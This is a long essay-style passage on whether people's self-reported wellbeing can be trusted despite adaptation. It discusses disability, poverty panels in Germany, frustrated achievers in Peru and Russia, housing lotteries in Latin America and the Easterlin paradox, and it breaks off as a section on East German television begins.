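Philosophers have argued about whether to believe disabled people who say their lives go well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* (2026), most disabled people report a high quality of life, much higher than non-disabled people estimate. The Reeve Foundation's *The Disability Paradox Explained* cites a University of Minnesota report that 82.4 per cent of American doctors think disabled people have a worse quality of life than others. Some philosophers and psychologists explain the gap by saying that adaptation has distorted disabled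 people's judgements.

The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes replies that this explanation assumes what it needs to prove. Critics cannot reject the testimony of people who say physical disability doesn't make their lives worse on the ground that it does. Without independent evidence, their reasoning is circular, much like that of a government that cites approval it has produced, although the critics dismiss evidence against their view rather than manufacture evidence for it. The encyclopedia adds that the same standard should apply to everyone. People who have a child or move to another country also acquire new goals and compare themselves with different people, but researchers don't usually dismiss their answers for that reason.

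The evidence is less favourable to Barnes's wider view, that disability is a "mere difference" which would not by itself make people worse off in a society without prejudice. Hiller's (2023) review, *How Does Disability Affect Wellbeing?*, found that disabled people in rich countries typically live good lives but report lower wellbeing on average. One of the best studies he describes, Lucas (2007), used large German and British surveys that followed the same people before and after they became disabled. Mild disability lowered life satisfaction slightly, while moderate and severe disability lowered it a great deal, and that loss was as large five years later. Even after Lucas allowed for changes in work and income, disabled people were half a standard deviation below where they had started.

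Other economists have found more adaptation in the same surveys, and one found that satisfaction eventually returned to about its earlier level. But Hiller shows that the popular belief in complete adaptation rests partly on a misreading of a famous 1978 study of 29 people with spinal injuries. They rated their past happiness at 4.41 out of 5 and their happiness about a year after the injury at 2.96, yet the study is often said to show that they became as happy as before.

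Hiller also describes a 1990 survey in which the share of disabled people who were satisfied with their lives fell steadily with severity.

| Severity of disability | Somewhat or very satisfied |
|---|---|
| Slight | 86% |
| Moderate | 80% |
| Somewhat severe | 61% |
| Very severe | 49% |

So the doctors are right about the average. But they would be wrong to conclude that a contented patient must be fooling herself, since even among the most severely disabled people, about half were satisfied. Satisfaction also fell as disability became more severe, which would not happen if adaptation made people content with anything. This counts against dismissing all the reports. Anyone who cites the low reports as proof that disability is harmful, while rejecting the high ones as distorted, is accepting only the reports that support their view.

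Hiller thinks prejudice and poor access probably don't explain the whole difference. Multiple sclerosis disrupts sleep, for example, and no change in public attitudes would prevent that. But he concedes no large study has fully separated the effects of a disability from those of how society treats disabled people. In a later summary, *How Disability Affects Well Being* (2025), he says his findings give some support to both sides.

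### Learning what a life is like

Disabled people adapt by acquiring skills, changing their goals and getting used to discomfort, among other things. A new skill improves what someone can do, but lower goals might only make them easier to please. One way to tell these apart is to ask people what they do as well as how they feel. The encyclopedia quotes Connie Panzarino, who was mostly paralysed and needed her food puréed. She ran a psychotherapy practice, served on several boards, made art by mouth and took her blender to restaurants so that she could eat lobster with her friends. A reader can recognise most of this as part of a good life without relying on her satisfaction.

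People's remaining objections can also help show whether their contentment is reasonable. Begon cites the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who observes that deaf people don't ask for compensation for being unable to hear music, but do insist that sign language is as valuable as speech. Their selective contentment suggests that they have judged which losses matter. Objecting to nothing would be more worrying, because it could be a sign of resignation. But someone can be selective and still accept an injustice. Jayamma fiercely defended her bodily integrity but accepted unequal pay at the brick kiln.

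A third consideration is that people who acquire a disability have experience of both lives. Someone who becomes blind at forty knows what it is like to see and what it is like to be blind, whereas a sighted doctor knows only what it is like to see. When the doctor imagines blindness, she may be imagining the shock of losing her sight, which is a real harm but is different from living as a blind person years later. Having lived both ways gives people who acquired a disability some authority, though memory is fallible and they can't compare the two lives directly. People disabled from birth have no earlier life to compare with. They were nevertheless more satisfied than people disabled later in a 1992 study that Hiller reports, with average scores of 5.30 and 4.97. This may be because they never had to rebuild their lives, which is as good an explanation as the one critics could give, that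 they don't know what they are missing.

### A true report and an unpaid debt

Begon distinguishes *well-being adaptive* preferences, which are a poor guide to a person's own interests, from *justice adaptive* preferences, which are a poor guide to what people are entitled to. Her examples show that a preference can be one without being the other. The distinction makes it unnecessary to settle whether contented people are mistaken before helping them.

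| | Good guide to the person's interests | Poor guide to the person's interests |
|---|---|---|
| **Good guide to entitlements** | Someone who wants to stay well nourished | The fox, who would enjoy the grapes but has no right to them |
| **Poor guide to entitlements** | A widow who goes hungry to feed her children | A kidnap victim who has grown attached to her captor |

A widow who accepts hunger may be choosing as well as anyone could in her position, so officials have no reason to call her irrational. But her acceptance does not reduce what she is owed, and it certainly does not reduce what other widows are owed.

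With this distinction, a ministry could believe the remote village, which reported more satisfaction than the better-off village on the main road, and still build its clinic first. Likewise, the government could not cite its citizens' satisfaction under policy B as proof that it owes them nothing more. Breakey reaches a similar position by a different argument. He accepts that people's adapted preferences are their own, but is cautious about letting them play certain roles in politics.

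Begon uses the distinction to defend the capability approach against Barnes, who argues that Nussbaum must dismiss disabled people who prefer their lives as they are. Barnes's criticism points to a circularity in Nussbaum's method. The list of central capabilities is supposed to reflect what people with reliable preferences value, but Nussbaum counts preferences as reliable only if they favour what is on the list. Begon would instead require only that people have had an opportunity before their rejection of it counts. If deaf people who have been shut out of good jobs decide that work is unimportant, their view is understandable but does not show that nobody is entitled to work. Their view would count if they had had good jobs and still thought so.

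On Begon's account, most disabled people's preferences pass this test, because a blind or deaf person can have every central capability in a society that accommodates her. Nussbaum's list once included using all five senses, which would have ruled out a flourishing life for anyone blind or deaf, but she later changed the entry to being able to use the senses. Begon accepts the awkward consequence that if deafness deprived people of no central capability, society would not owe a cure even to those who wanted one.

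Begon's treatment of severe paralysis and chronic pain is less convincing. Because these conditions remove a central capability whatever society does, she would not let people who have them veto mobility or freedom from pain as entitlements for everyone, though she stresses that few would want to. But a woman paralysed at forty has had decades of mobility, so by Begon's own test of experience, her opinion of its importance should count.

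### The licence to overrule

A government that may discount reports as adapted can also discount the reports of people who simply disagree with it. Suppose officials want to move a fishing village to a town. The villagers report a wellbeing of 7. Officials score their outcomes at 4 and conclude that their aspirations are low, at about 2. After the move, the villagers report 4. Officials score their outcomes in the town at 5 and conclude that their aspirations have risen to 6, so the villagers are frustrated achievers whose lives have improved.

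This may be true, but the villagers would give the same answers if their standard had stayed at 5 and their outcomes had really fallen from 7 to 4, perhaps because the officials' list left out living among relatives and working on the water. Once officials can choose the aspiration that explains away each answer, nothing the villagers say can count against the move. Barnes warns that misapplied talk of adaptive preferences can "entrench pre-existing biases", and Begon adds that wrongly silencing a group that already suffers injustice is itself an injustice.

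Capability theorists reply that giving up the concept would also harm the people Barnes wants to protect. Begon writes that if officials took every contented answer at face value, they might not recognise oppression as mistreatment, because no one complains. Most capability theorists, like Nussbaum, would leave people free not to use their opportunities, so they could support offering the villagers houses in the town, but not emptying the village.

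That suggests officials may disregard contentment when it would be used to deny people something, but not when people use it to refuse something. Under this rule, the forced move would not go ahead and the remote village would still get its clinic. The rule also prevents officials from using adaptation to dismiss complaints, since discontented people are asking for something too. These people might still be asking for more than they are owed, but officials would have to show this from what they already have, not from how their hopes arose.

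The limit works less well when opportunities compete. A clinic uses money that the villagers might have preferred to spend on a temple, and a new road may bring in trawlers that end the fishing. Somebody then has to decide which opportunities matter more, and officials who have already classed the villagers' preferences as unreliable are poorly placed to ask the villagers.

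## Do people get used to poverty?

If officials knew how far people's standards move, they could not choose whichever aspiration explained away the fishing villagers' answers. Sen's claim that long hardship leaves little trace in wellbeing reports also depends on how far standards move. Economists can test part of this claim by following people who become poor and seeing whether their satisfaction recovers while they are still poor.

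### How a survey can show adaptation

Poor and rich people may differ in temperament or in what they mean by a score of 7, so comparing them at one moment is not enough. A *panel survey* questions the same people every year, which lets researchers compare each person's answers during hardship with her answers before it. This removes any difference between people that stays constant over time.

Suppose a shopkeeper's outcome and aspiration are both 5, so she reports 5. Her shop fails, her outcome drops to 3 and stays there, and she reports 3. If her aspiration then falls by half a point a year, she will report 3.5 after one year and 5 after four, although she is no less poor. If her aspiration stays at 5, she will keep reporting 3.

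Panel surveys detect recoveries of this kind. Clark, Diener and colleagues used twenty rounds of a German panel to track life satisfaction around major events. Their results were consistent with complete adaptation to marriage, divorce, widowhood, the birth of a child and being laid off, but unemployed men showed little sign of adapting.

### Falling into poverty in Germany

*Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data* (Clark, D'Ambrosio and Ghislandi, 2014) applied the same method to poverty, using about 438,000 answers from almost 54,000 people in Germany between 1985 and 2012. It counted people as poor if their household income, adjusted for household size, was below 60 per cent of the national median. Average life satisfaction was close to 7 out of 10.

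People reported less satisfaction when they were poor, and the loss was larger the poorer they were. Someone just below the poverty line rated her life 0.14 points lower than she did when she was not poor. At half the poverty line the loss was 0.35 points, about as much as people lose when they separate from a spouse. These figures exclude the effect of unemployment, which by itself lowered satisfaction by 0.68 points.

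Clark and colleagues looked for adaptation in about 8,100 cases in which a person became poor for the first time during the survey. They estimated the loss of satisfaction separately for each length of time in poverty. If people adapt, the loss should shrink towards zero the longer they stay poor.

| Time in poverty | Everyone | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | −0.225 | −0.142 | −0.291 |
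| 1–2 years | −0.247 | −0.277 | −0.227 |
| 2–3 years | −0.218 | −0.172 | −0.252 |
| 3–4 years | −0.247 | −0.283 | −0.216 |
| 4–5 years | −0.271 | −0.208 | −0.305 |
| Over 5 years | −0.207 | −0.313 | −0.128 |

The estimated losses do not shrink. Men who had been poor for more than five years were, if anything, less satisfied than men who had just become poor. Allowing for sampling error, the true loss for everyone after five years probably lies between 0.11 and 0.30, which rules out a full recovery but not a recovery of about half.

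Women are a partial exception, since their loss of wellbeing after five years was less than half what it had been in the first year. The improvement came from women who were at least 60 when they became poor, and Clark and colleagues suggest that it may be linked to widowhood. If so, these women may have been recovering from bereavement rather than getting used to poverty. The evidence is thin, because fewer than 300 of about 4,600 spells of poverty among women lasted five years.

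### Could something else explain the flat line?

People might adapt to being poor while also becoming poorer, so that the two effects cancel out. Clark and colleagues accounted for how far below the poverty line each person was, and the pattern stayed the same. It also held when they used a poverty line fixed in 1992 and adjusted only for prices. Under a relative line, by contrast, a person can become poor just because others get richer.

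The result probably doesn't just repeat what economists already knew about unemployment, because fewer than one in ten of the people who became poor lost work at the same time. The satisfaction of those who did fell further at first and then recovered more than that of other poor people, probably because many found jobs while their households stayed poor. About a quarter became poor when the size of their household changed, often because a child was born, and they showed no adaptation.

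A harder problem is that people who escape poverty quickly are missing from the later rows of the table. If resilient people both adapt and escape sooner, the later rows will make adaptation look rarer than it is. Clark and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only spells of poverty longer than four years. The loss was 0.30 in the first year and 0.28 after five, so it still barely changed. Nobody can know how the people who escaped would have felt if they had stayed poor, but this check makes it unlikely that their departure produced the result.

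In a draft covering a shorter period, Clark, D'Ambrosio and Ghislandi (2013) also found that people who had once been poor reported lower satisfaction even after they had escaped poverty. This lasting effect is the opposite of what Sen worried about, which was that hardship would push people's reports up.

### Losing income in Britain

Ten years of data from the British Household Panel Survey make it possible to compare people who have the same income now but had different incomes in the past. For example, one of two people on £15,000 a year may have had £25,000 five years ago. If she has got used to the loss, the two should be equally satisfied with their finances.

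In the survey, people whose incomes had fallen, either from one year to the next or over longer periods, were less satisfied than people on the same income whose incomes had been steady. People whose incomes had risen over the longer periods were no more satisfied than the steady group, which suggests they had got used to the gain. Satisfaction may therefore be a poor guide to inequality, but more because people adapt to gains than because they adapt to losses. Neither kind of adaptation explains why people whose incomes had just risen from one year to the next were also less satisfied than those with steady incomes.

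### What the panels miss

Some adaptation may happen too fast for an annual survey to detect. The German panel interviews people early in the year and asks about the previous year's income, so a person may have been poor for many months before the survey first records her satisfaction in poverty. If she had already adapted, the researchers would see only the part of the drop in her satisfaction that remained. This is a real possibility because the recorded drops are so small. People's real incomes fell by more than 40 per cent on average when they became poor, yet a typical person who had reported a satisfaction of 7 would still report about 6.8. The figures show that satisfaction stays down, but not whether it fell as far as it should have.

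Scale shifts can look like adaptation or hide it. A shift like the farmer's after she heard of the famine would raise the shopkeeper's answer, and she would seem to have adapted. Clark and colleagues argue that researchers need not choose between adaptation and scale shifts when answers do not recover. Their argument deals with that kind of shift but not with the reverse. The shopkeeper might become more content with her life but also start to reserve the middle numbers for people with steady work, which would keep her answer at 3. Her circumstances could also get worse in ways that income doesn't capture, as when she uses up her savings or can't replace a broken washing machine, and her answer would stay flat if her hopes fell at the same rate.

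The most serious gap concerns the people Sen had in mind. A panel survey can measure adaptation only in people whose lives were better when the survey began, and someone born into poverty has no answer from a better time to compare with her present one. Clark and colleagues had to leave people who were already poor when they joined the survey out of the adaptation analysis, because they didn't know how long these people had been poor. They split their sample by father's education, a rough sign of the kind of home each person grew up in, and found similar results in every group. But even adults who grew up in modest homes had known something better before they became poor.

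### Evidence from poorer countries

Poverty in Germany also differs from poverty in a village without clean water. Samman and Santos (2013), who studied Chile, expected that poverty might reduce satisfaction more in developing countries because absolute need is greater there. They added that when poverty falls quickly, as it had in Chile, people who remain poor may become more sensitive to how they compare with others. Both effects would make poor people less content, the opposite of what Sen feared.

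Researchers have studied poorer countries less, and their results are mixed. In six slum settlements in Kolkata, 164 residents, most of them women, reported about the same life satisfaction as a representative sample from another large Indian city. That looks like the contentment Sen described, but the residents were least satisfied with their finances and most satisfied with their relationships, so they had not simply stopped noticing what they lacked. Those with lower incomes, worse health or less schooling also tended to be less satisfied. Residents' friends and families may have made up for part of the deprivation.

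*The validity of subjective assessments of deprivation* (2025) compares deprived and better-off residents of cities in three emerging economies, using both objective information and people's own assessments. Development studies commonly assumes that poor people are reconciled to deprivation, while psychologists readily rely on self-reports. The paper concludes that people's assessments of deprivation are valid. This is good evidence against dismissing what poor people say, but weaker evidence that their standards have not moved at all, because reports can rank people correctly and still understate the differences between them. For example, suppose poor residents with an outcome of 2 and an aspiration of 4 report 3, while better-off residents with an outcome of 8 and an aspiration of 6 report 7. The reports rank the groups correctly but show a gap of 4, when the gap in outcomes is 6.

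There is some evidence that people in rural parts of the developing world get used to poverty. *Subjective wellbeing and income* finds that people there with higher incomes are more satisfied, but the link weakens once the analysis allows for adaptation and for comparison with others. Very low incomes therefore do not prevent people from adapting, though comparison had a stronger effect than adaptation.

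Evidence from urban Ethiopia bears more directly on people with a history of poverty. *The Persistence of Subjective Poverty in Urban Ethiopia* (Alem, Köhlin and Stage, 2014) uses data spanning 15 years of rapid growth. Fewer households were poor by the end, measured by consumption, but the share who considered themselves poor hardly changed. Households that had been poor still saw themselves as poor even when their consumption improved. If hardship had led them to expect very little, a modest improvement should have felt like plenty. However, their consumption may have improved more than their housing or security, and seeing oneself as poor is different from being dissatisfied with life.

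The same research found that a household's position relative to others strongly influenced whether it considered itself poor. Alem (2014), in *Life Satisfaction in Urban Ethiopia*, also found, across three rounds of interviews, that people were less satisfied when they compared badly with others or with their own past. A woman who has always been poor has no richer past to compare badly with, and if everyone she knows is equally poor, she doesn't compare badly with them either. Her satisfaction could be high for reasons that hardly apply to a German who has just lost 40 per cent of her income.

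### What remains of the capability objection

The evidence counts strongly against the general claim that people soon get used to being poor. A government that relied on wellbeing reports in a country like Germany would see that people who become poor remain worse off for at least five years. Van der Deijl's epistemic argument, that deprived people report happiness they do not have, is much weaker for this group. It may still hold for people deprived all their lives, whom the German analysis leaves out.

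This objection is narrower, but it matters for how officials spend money. If lifelong deprivation does lower people's standards, a ministry that directs aid to the people who report the least satisfaction will reach the newly poor but miss remote villages that have always been poor.

None of this refutes the axiological argument that a person can be happy and still not be doing well. The argument requires only that a malnourished widow could be content, and survey averages cannot rule that out. But that possibility alone is a weak reason to stop using a measure that detects most hardship. Critics who want governments to abandon wellbeing reports still need evidence that such cases are common.

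The panels also do not test the kind of adaptation that the circularity depends on. They show what happens when people's circumstances get worse while they can still see how others live. Poor Germans have better-off neighbours and watch the same television as them, which may keep their standards up. Policy B leaves people's circumstances alone but removes the comparison, so the persistent dissatisfaction of poor Germans is little reassurance about a government that controls the news.

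## Happy peasants and frustrated achievers: how rising aspirations change reports

Germans who became poor kept reporting lower wellbeing for years. Reports are a worse guide when people's lives improve, because people may come to expect more as quickly as they get it. Carol Graham of the Brookings Institution calls this the problem of the "happy peasant and frustrated achiever" in *Why Societies Stay Stuck in Bad Equilibrium* (2009). Very poor people sometimes report fairly high wellbeing, while people who have got ahead report lower wellbeing and complain more.

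### Gainers who said they were worse off

The frustrated achievers first appeared in surveys from Peru and Russia. Graham and Pettinato (2001), in *Frustrated Achievers*, compared how much households' living standards had changed with how much people thought they had. For Peru, they had spending figures for 500 households in 1991 and 2000, adjusted for prices and household size. In 2000, interviewers also asked people whether their household's economic situation was better or worse than 10 to 15 years earlier.

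Spending had risen by at least 30 per cent in 58 per cent of the households. Yet 45 per cent of all respondents said they were worse off, and only 31 per cent said they were better off.

| Change in spending, 1991–2000 | Said they were worse off | Said they were better off |
|---|---|---|
| Rose by 100% or more | 43% | 33% |
| Rose by 30–99% | 43% | 29% |
| Changed by less than 30% | 45% | 33% |
| Fell by 30% or more | 57% | 24% |

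Graham and Pettinato used the term "frustrated achievers" for people whose spending had risen by 30 per cent or more but who said they were worse off. In the table, people whose spending had hardly changed were just as negative, so it does not support the term's suggestion that getting ahead had frustrated them. Gains made almost no difference to how people judged their progress, but large losses did.

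In Russia the two researchers followed more than 2,000 households from 1995 to 1998, when the economy was in turmoil and most households were losing income. Among people whose income had at least doubled, 72 per cent said their situation had got worse, compared with 76 per cent of those whose income had fallen.

Neither question was about satisfaction with life, and people can think they have slipped back without being miserable. Only 23 per cent of the Peruvians called their present standard of living bad or very bad. But in Peru the frustrated achievers were less satisfied with their standard of living than other gainers were, and in Russia they were less satisfied with their lives.

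### Rising standards or bad data

Graham and Pettinato think the main reason is that people who get ahead start comparing themselves with richer people. In Peru, 34 per cent of frustrated achievers thought they had done worse than the rest of the country, against 14 per cent of the other gainers. Frustration was also more common in cities, where richer people are easier to see. There, 49 per cent of gainers said they were worse off, compared with 20 per cent in the country. The poorest fifth were less negative than the middle fifth. Graham and Pettinato cite the sociologist Robert Merton's analysis of American soldiers, in which infantrymen, who rarely won promotion, were more satisfied with themselves than airmen, who often did. An airman who was promoted saw that most of his friends had been promoted too.

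Their other explanation is instability. Someone whose income has doubled this year, and may halve next year, has good reason not to feel better off. In Russia, the frustrated achievers did have less stable incomes than the other gainers. In Peru, however, their spending had been slightly steadier than that of the other gainers, so instability cannot explain both cases.

A rival explanation is that frustrated achievers are gloomy by temperament. A gloomy person will say that she is worse off, that others have done better and that her prospects are poor, so the link between these answers is weak evidence that comparison causes frustration. Graham and Pettinato concede that they don't know which way the causation runs. Temperament would explain why some gainers complained and others did not, but it would explain why gainers as a group were so negative only if gloomy people were more likely to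 get ahead. Graham later suggested that they might be, because people who are already driven and dissatisfied are more likely to leave a poor village and remain dissatisfied in the city.

The figures may also be wrong. The Peruvian question covered the previous 10 to 15 years, but the spending data went back only nine, to just after a period of hyperinflation. Suppose a family spent 100 in 1987, 50 in 1991 and 80 in 2000. By the researchers' measure its spending rose by 60 per cent, but the family would be right to say it was worse off than in 1987. When Graham and Pettinato measured gains from 1994 instead of 1991, people with larger gains did judge their progress more favourably, perhaps because recent gains are easier to remember.

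Errors in recorded income cause a different problem, which is probably worse in Russia, where the researchers had data on income instead of spending. If a household earns 100 in both years but interviewers write down 60 in the first and 130 in the second, its income seems to have more than doubled. A group of households with very large recorded gains will contain many such mistakes, and people in the misrecorded households have no reason to say that life has improved. Given these doubts, the Peruvian and Russian figures are good evidence that people's judgements of their own progress differ from official measures of it, but only suggestive evidence that rising aspirations are the cause.

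### Getting used to a better house

If aspirations catch up with gains, people's reports should rise after an improvement and then fall back, even though they keep what they gained. Graham cites research by Rafael Di Tella on the German panel, in which most people got used to a large rise in income within a year, while the effect of a gain in status, such as a promotion, lasted up to five years.

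A randomised trial is a better test than a survey because gloomy people are as likely to gain as cheerful ones. The charity TECHO (Un Techo para Mi País) builds prefabricated houses for the poorest families in Latin American slums. Each house is six metres by three, with a raised floor, solid walls and a tin roof that keep out damp, insects and rain, but it has no kitchen, bathroom or running water. It costs less than $1,000, of which the family pays a tenth. TECHO could not build for everyone who qualified, so it chose families by lottery in each settlement.

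*The Half-Life of Happiness* (Galiani, Gertler and Undurraga, 2015) used these lotteries to study 2,373 households in 74 settlements in El Salvador, Mexico and Uruguay. TECHO offered a house to 57 per cent of them, and about 85 per cent of those families got one. Most of those who did not could not afford their share of the cost. TECHO built the houses in two phases. The researchers carried out one follow-up survey in each country, about 24 months after first-phase families got their houses and about 16 months after second-phase families did.

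After 16 months, families who had won the lottery were about 20 percentage points more likely than those who had lost to say they were satisfied with their quality of life. After 24 months the difference was about 8 points, a 60 per cent drop. Satisfaction with the floor, walls, roof and protection from rain rose more at first, then lost 41 to 55 per cent of its gain. The winners were still more satisfied than the losers on every measure.

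The trial has weaknesses. The 16-month and 24-month figures come from different families, and TECHO did not choose at random which settlements came first, although the two groups had given similar answers before the building began. The fading was statistically significant only in Mexico, which had the largest sample, but the estimates for El Salvador and Uruguay were about as large. Many of the losing families in El Salvador did not answer the question about quality of life, so the researchers cautiously counted 84 of them as satisfied. Without this assumption, the estimated share of the gain that faded would have been 63 per cent, which is hardly different.

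In a 2017 version of the paper, Galiani and colleagues forecast that the gain would disappear entirely after 28 months. This forecast goes well beyond the data. A straight line through the two measurements reaches zero at about 29 months, but if the gain shrank by the same proportion each month, a quarter of the gain measured at 16 months would remain at month 28.

The most natural explanation is that the families came to see a dry floor as something a house should have rather than as a luxury. Some may instead have changed how they used the answer options, and wear and tear may have played a small part, though it could hardly explain this much change in eight months. The trial counts against some psychologists' expectation that people would not adapt to things as basic as shelter. Together with the German evidence on poverty, it suggests that people get used to gains more readily than to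 losses, but the comparison is rough because the Germans who became poor differ in many ways from the slum families who got a house.

The trial also shows how much a programme's measured benefit can depend on when people are surveyed. A ministry that surveyed its housing programme after 16 months would find two and a half times the benefit it would find after 24 months.

### Richer countries and the Easterlin paradox

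If whole populations get used to gains in this way, economic growth should do little for average satisfaction, as the economist Richard Easterlin argued in 1974. In its present form, the Easterlin paradox is that richer people and richer countries report more satisfaction at any one time, but over the long run satisfaction does not rise faster in countries whose economies grow faster. According to O'Connor (2026), in *The Easterlin Paradox*, satisfaction has risen over long periods in most countries, but for reasons that have little to do with growth.

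O'Connor, who worked with Easterlin and defends the paradox, cites their study of up to 123 countries. Even by their largest estimate, an extra percentage point of growth every year would take about a century to raise average satisfaction by one point. Growth did no more for satisfaction in poor countries than in rich ones. In Brazil, income more than doubled while satisfaction rose only a little.

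Critics such as the economists Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers find a clear link between income and satisfaction, and the dispute is largely about method. O'Connor reasonably accepts only trends of at least ten years, because satisfaction falls in a recession and recovers afterwards, which can make it look as if growth raised satisfaction. He also sets apart 13 formerly communist countries whose surveys began only after their economies had collapsed, since their satisfaction may have been recovering from the collapse. A critic could fairly reply that recovery is also growth, and that people in those countries were glad of it.

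Even if the paradox holds, rising aspirations are only one possible reason for it. Growth can bring pollution, crowded cities and a loss of trust, which would cancel some of its benefits. Prati and Senik would say that people did become happier but changed what they meant by the numbers they reported. O'Connor himself reports that satisfaction is more likely to rise with growth where inequality is stable or falling, and Easterlin thought that full employment and a social safety net produced lasting gains in satisfaction.

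Another explanation is that people care about their place in the income distribution, and growth cannot move everyone up. Quispe-Torreblanca, De Neve and Brown tested this in *Social status and the relationship between income rank and well-being in 109 nations* (2026) on more than 90,000 people in the Gallup World Poll. They define a person's rank as the share of other people who earn less. The third of five earners earns more than two of the other four, so her rank is 0.5. If every income doubles, her rank doesn't change, and the average rank is 0.5 whatever happens to the economy.

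In 80 per cent of the countries, people's wellbeing was more closely linked to their income rank than to their income or to how far others were ahead of them. With other differences between people and countries taken into account, people at the top of their country's income ranking reported wellbeing almost one point higher on the 0 to 10 scale than people at the bottom, about twice the difference between unemployment and a full-time job. Income itself then made no significant difference. Rank mattered less in countries where more people volunteered and helped strangers, and about three times as much in the most materialistic countries as in the least.

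These results would explain the paradox without anybody getting used to anything, but they are fragile. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues did not observe what happened when someone's rank changed, and the link with rank disappeared when they adjusted income for household size. They suggest that people compare the incomes they can see and do not divide by family size. That may be right, but a couple lives much better than a family of six on the same income, so one would expect a real effect of status to survive the adjustment.

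### Contentment that leaves things as they are

Happy peasants worry Graham more than frustrated achievers do. She accepts that adapting to hardship is good for the person who does it, but argues that it can be bad for society as a whole, because people who have got used to corruption, crime or poor hospitals put less pressure on their rulers to address them. These problems then last, which gives people more reason to get used to them. She thinks this helps explain why Mobutu in Zaire and Fujimori in Peru stayed in power longer than most observers expected.

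In one of her examples, 82 per cent of Kenyans in the Gallup poll were satisfied with their health system, the same share as in the United States. In another, Afghans, after decades of war, reported about as much happiness as Latin Americans, but placed themselves well below the world average when asked how close they were to the best possible life. Happy answers therefore need not mean that people have stopped noticing what they lack.

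The statistical evidence is weaker. With Soumya Chattopadhyay, Graham used Latin American surveys to test whether crime hurts people less where it is normal. They estimated each person's risk of becoming a victim from her age, wealth, city, national crime rate and other factors. They treated the part of her experience that this estimate didn't explain as a sign of how normal crime was around her. Being a victim lowered happiness by 0.536 in the units of their model, while a one-unit increase in the unexplained part raised it by 0.446. They interpreted this increase as adaptation. But if the unexplained part is a person's actual experience minus her estimated risk, becoming a victim raises it by 1. The two effects then always occur together, so every victim has a net loss of 0.09, however common crime is where she lives.

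A survey from Africa gives a fairer test. Each step up in how often people had been victims lowered their rating of their living conditions by 0.079 among those who felt safe and by 0.046 among those who did not. Graham predicts this pattern, but the samples are too small to rule out chance.

Her argument also holds only if contentment is what keeps people from acting. But she notes that refusing to pay bribes is slow, costly and sometimes dangerous when everybody else pays them, which would keep corruption going even if everyone hated it. Medellín, Colombia, once had one of the highest murder rates in the world, but cut it sharply under an energetic mayor after the violence had become intolerable. This fits her view that change begins when people stop putting up with things, but it also shows that adaptation has limits. The strongest support for her argument comes from outside her work,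 in the Chinese survey that linked satisfaction to trust in officials, and trust to less willingness to protest.

### Better and less happy

Discontent can be a sign that a society is improving. Berggren (2026) models this formally in *Happiness, Higher Wants, and Policy Evaluation*. He borrows the idea that people raise their expectations when their circumstances improve, so that the pleasure fades, from the philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer. He also draws on the economist Frank Knight's idea that people do well partly by getting what they already want and partly by learning to want better and more demanding things.

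People in the model can invest in broadening their outlook. Doing so is valuable in itself, but it also raises the standard by which they judge their lives. When that value is counted, a person does best to keep developing, and her expectations keep rising. She may then report less satisfaction than if she had never begun. As Berggren puts it, such lives may be "better yet less happy". Schools and promotion on merit could therefore make people better off and still look harmful in a survey.

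The report formula can illustrate the point, though it is much cruder than a model in which people choose their own path over time. Suppose welfare is a person's report plus a bonus for each point of aspiration. Policy A is the clinics, policy B is the censorship, and policy C is the secondary schools.

| | Report | Aspiration | Welfare, bonus of 0.5 | Welfare, bonus of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
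| Start | 5 | 4 | 7.0 | 9.8 |
| Policy A | 7 | 4 | 9.0 | 11.8 |
| Policy B | 7 | 2 | 8.0 | 9.4 |
| Policy C | 4 | 7 | 7.5 | 12.4 |

With the smaller bonus, the schools are an improvement but rank below the clinics and even the censorship. With the larger one, the schools are the best policy and the censorship leaves people worse off than doing nothing. The ranking depends on the size of the bonus, which we can't determine from satisfaction surveys.

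The model shows that welfare and reports can diverge if growth is valuable, but it gives a hedonist, who would set the bonus at zero, no reason to think that growth is valuable. The table also adds the bonus for every rise in aspiration, which cannot be right. An advertiser who makes people long for a bigger car has raised their aspirations, but Knight had better wants in mind, not just more expensive ones. Someone therefore has to judge which wants are better before applying the bonus.

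That gives a government an excuse. If its schools teach badly and leave pupils miserable, officials could claim that the pupils have merely learned to expect more, much as the officials who moved the fishing village did. Berggren recommends that governments measure changes in expectations, and collect indicators of meaning and personal growth, alongside satisfaction. This would help to distinguish frustrated achievers from people who are frustrated without having made such gains, particularly if officials also tested whether pupils could read.

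### What a system that maximises reports would avoid

A government guided only by wellbeing reports would close the schools of policy C and avoid anything else that raised hopes faster than living standards. It might keep promotion rare, as it was in Merton's infantry. It might also discourage villagers from moving to the city, because studies of Chinese migrants cited by Graham found them materially better off than before but more frustrated, since they had begun to compare themselves with city people. It would do best to finish any improvements to people's lives shortly before a survey, so that people had not yet got used to them.

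Some of the system's policies would be good. If people get used to gains but not to losses, it would work hard to prevent unemployment and sudden poverty, and it would promote steady growth over booms and crashes. Even people who dislike its neglect of schools should want these policies.

Defenders of reports can say that a patient government would not close the schools. Education may bring the pupils better health and better jobs, so that the 4 under policy C becomes a 7 in twenty years. That could happen, but only if the better jobs arrived faster than people came to expect them. The economist Albert Hirschman thought that expectations often rose first. He compared a developing country to a traffic jam in a tunnel, where drivers cheer up when the next lane starts to move, because they expect their own to follow, and become angry if it doesn't. If he was right, reports might rise when the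 schools opened and fall when the first pupils looked for work. A government that judged its programmes by each year's survey would then keep opening schools while they gave people hope, and lose interest in them when the pupils most needed jobs.

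## Can a state raise satisfaction through what people watch and know?

The circularity matters in practice only if a government can raise wellbeing reports as policy B does, by keeping people from learning how others live. Researchers can seldom test this, because governments that control the news rarely lift the controls for only some people. Divided Germany allowed a test because hills and distance kept West German television from reaching some East Germans, while others could watch it.

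### Dresden without Western television

By the 1980s, 85 to 90 per cent of East Germans regularly watched West German television. The signal did not reach most of the Dresden district in the south-east, which other East Germans called the "valley of the clueless". Many scholars believed that the broadcasts undermined the communist government, partly by showing viewers how much better off West Germans were. Kern and Hainmueller (2009) tested this in *Opium for the Masses*, using a formerly secret survey by East Germany's Central Institute for Youth Research. Between November 1988 and February 1989, less than a year before the Berlin Wall fell, the institute questioned 3,564 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, in eight districts.

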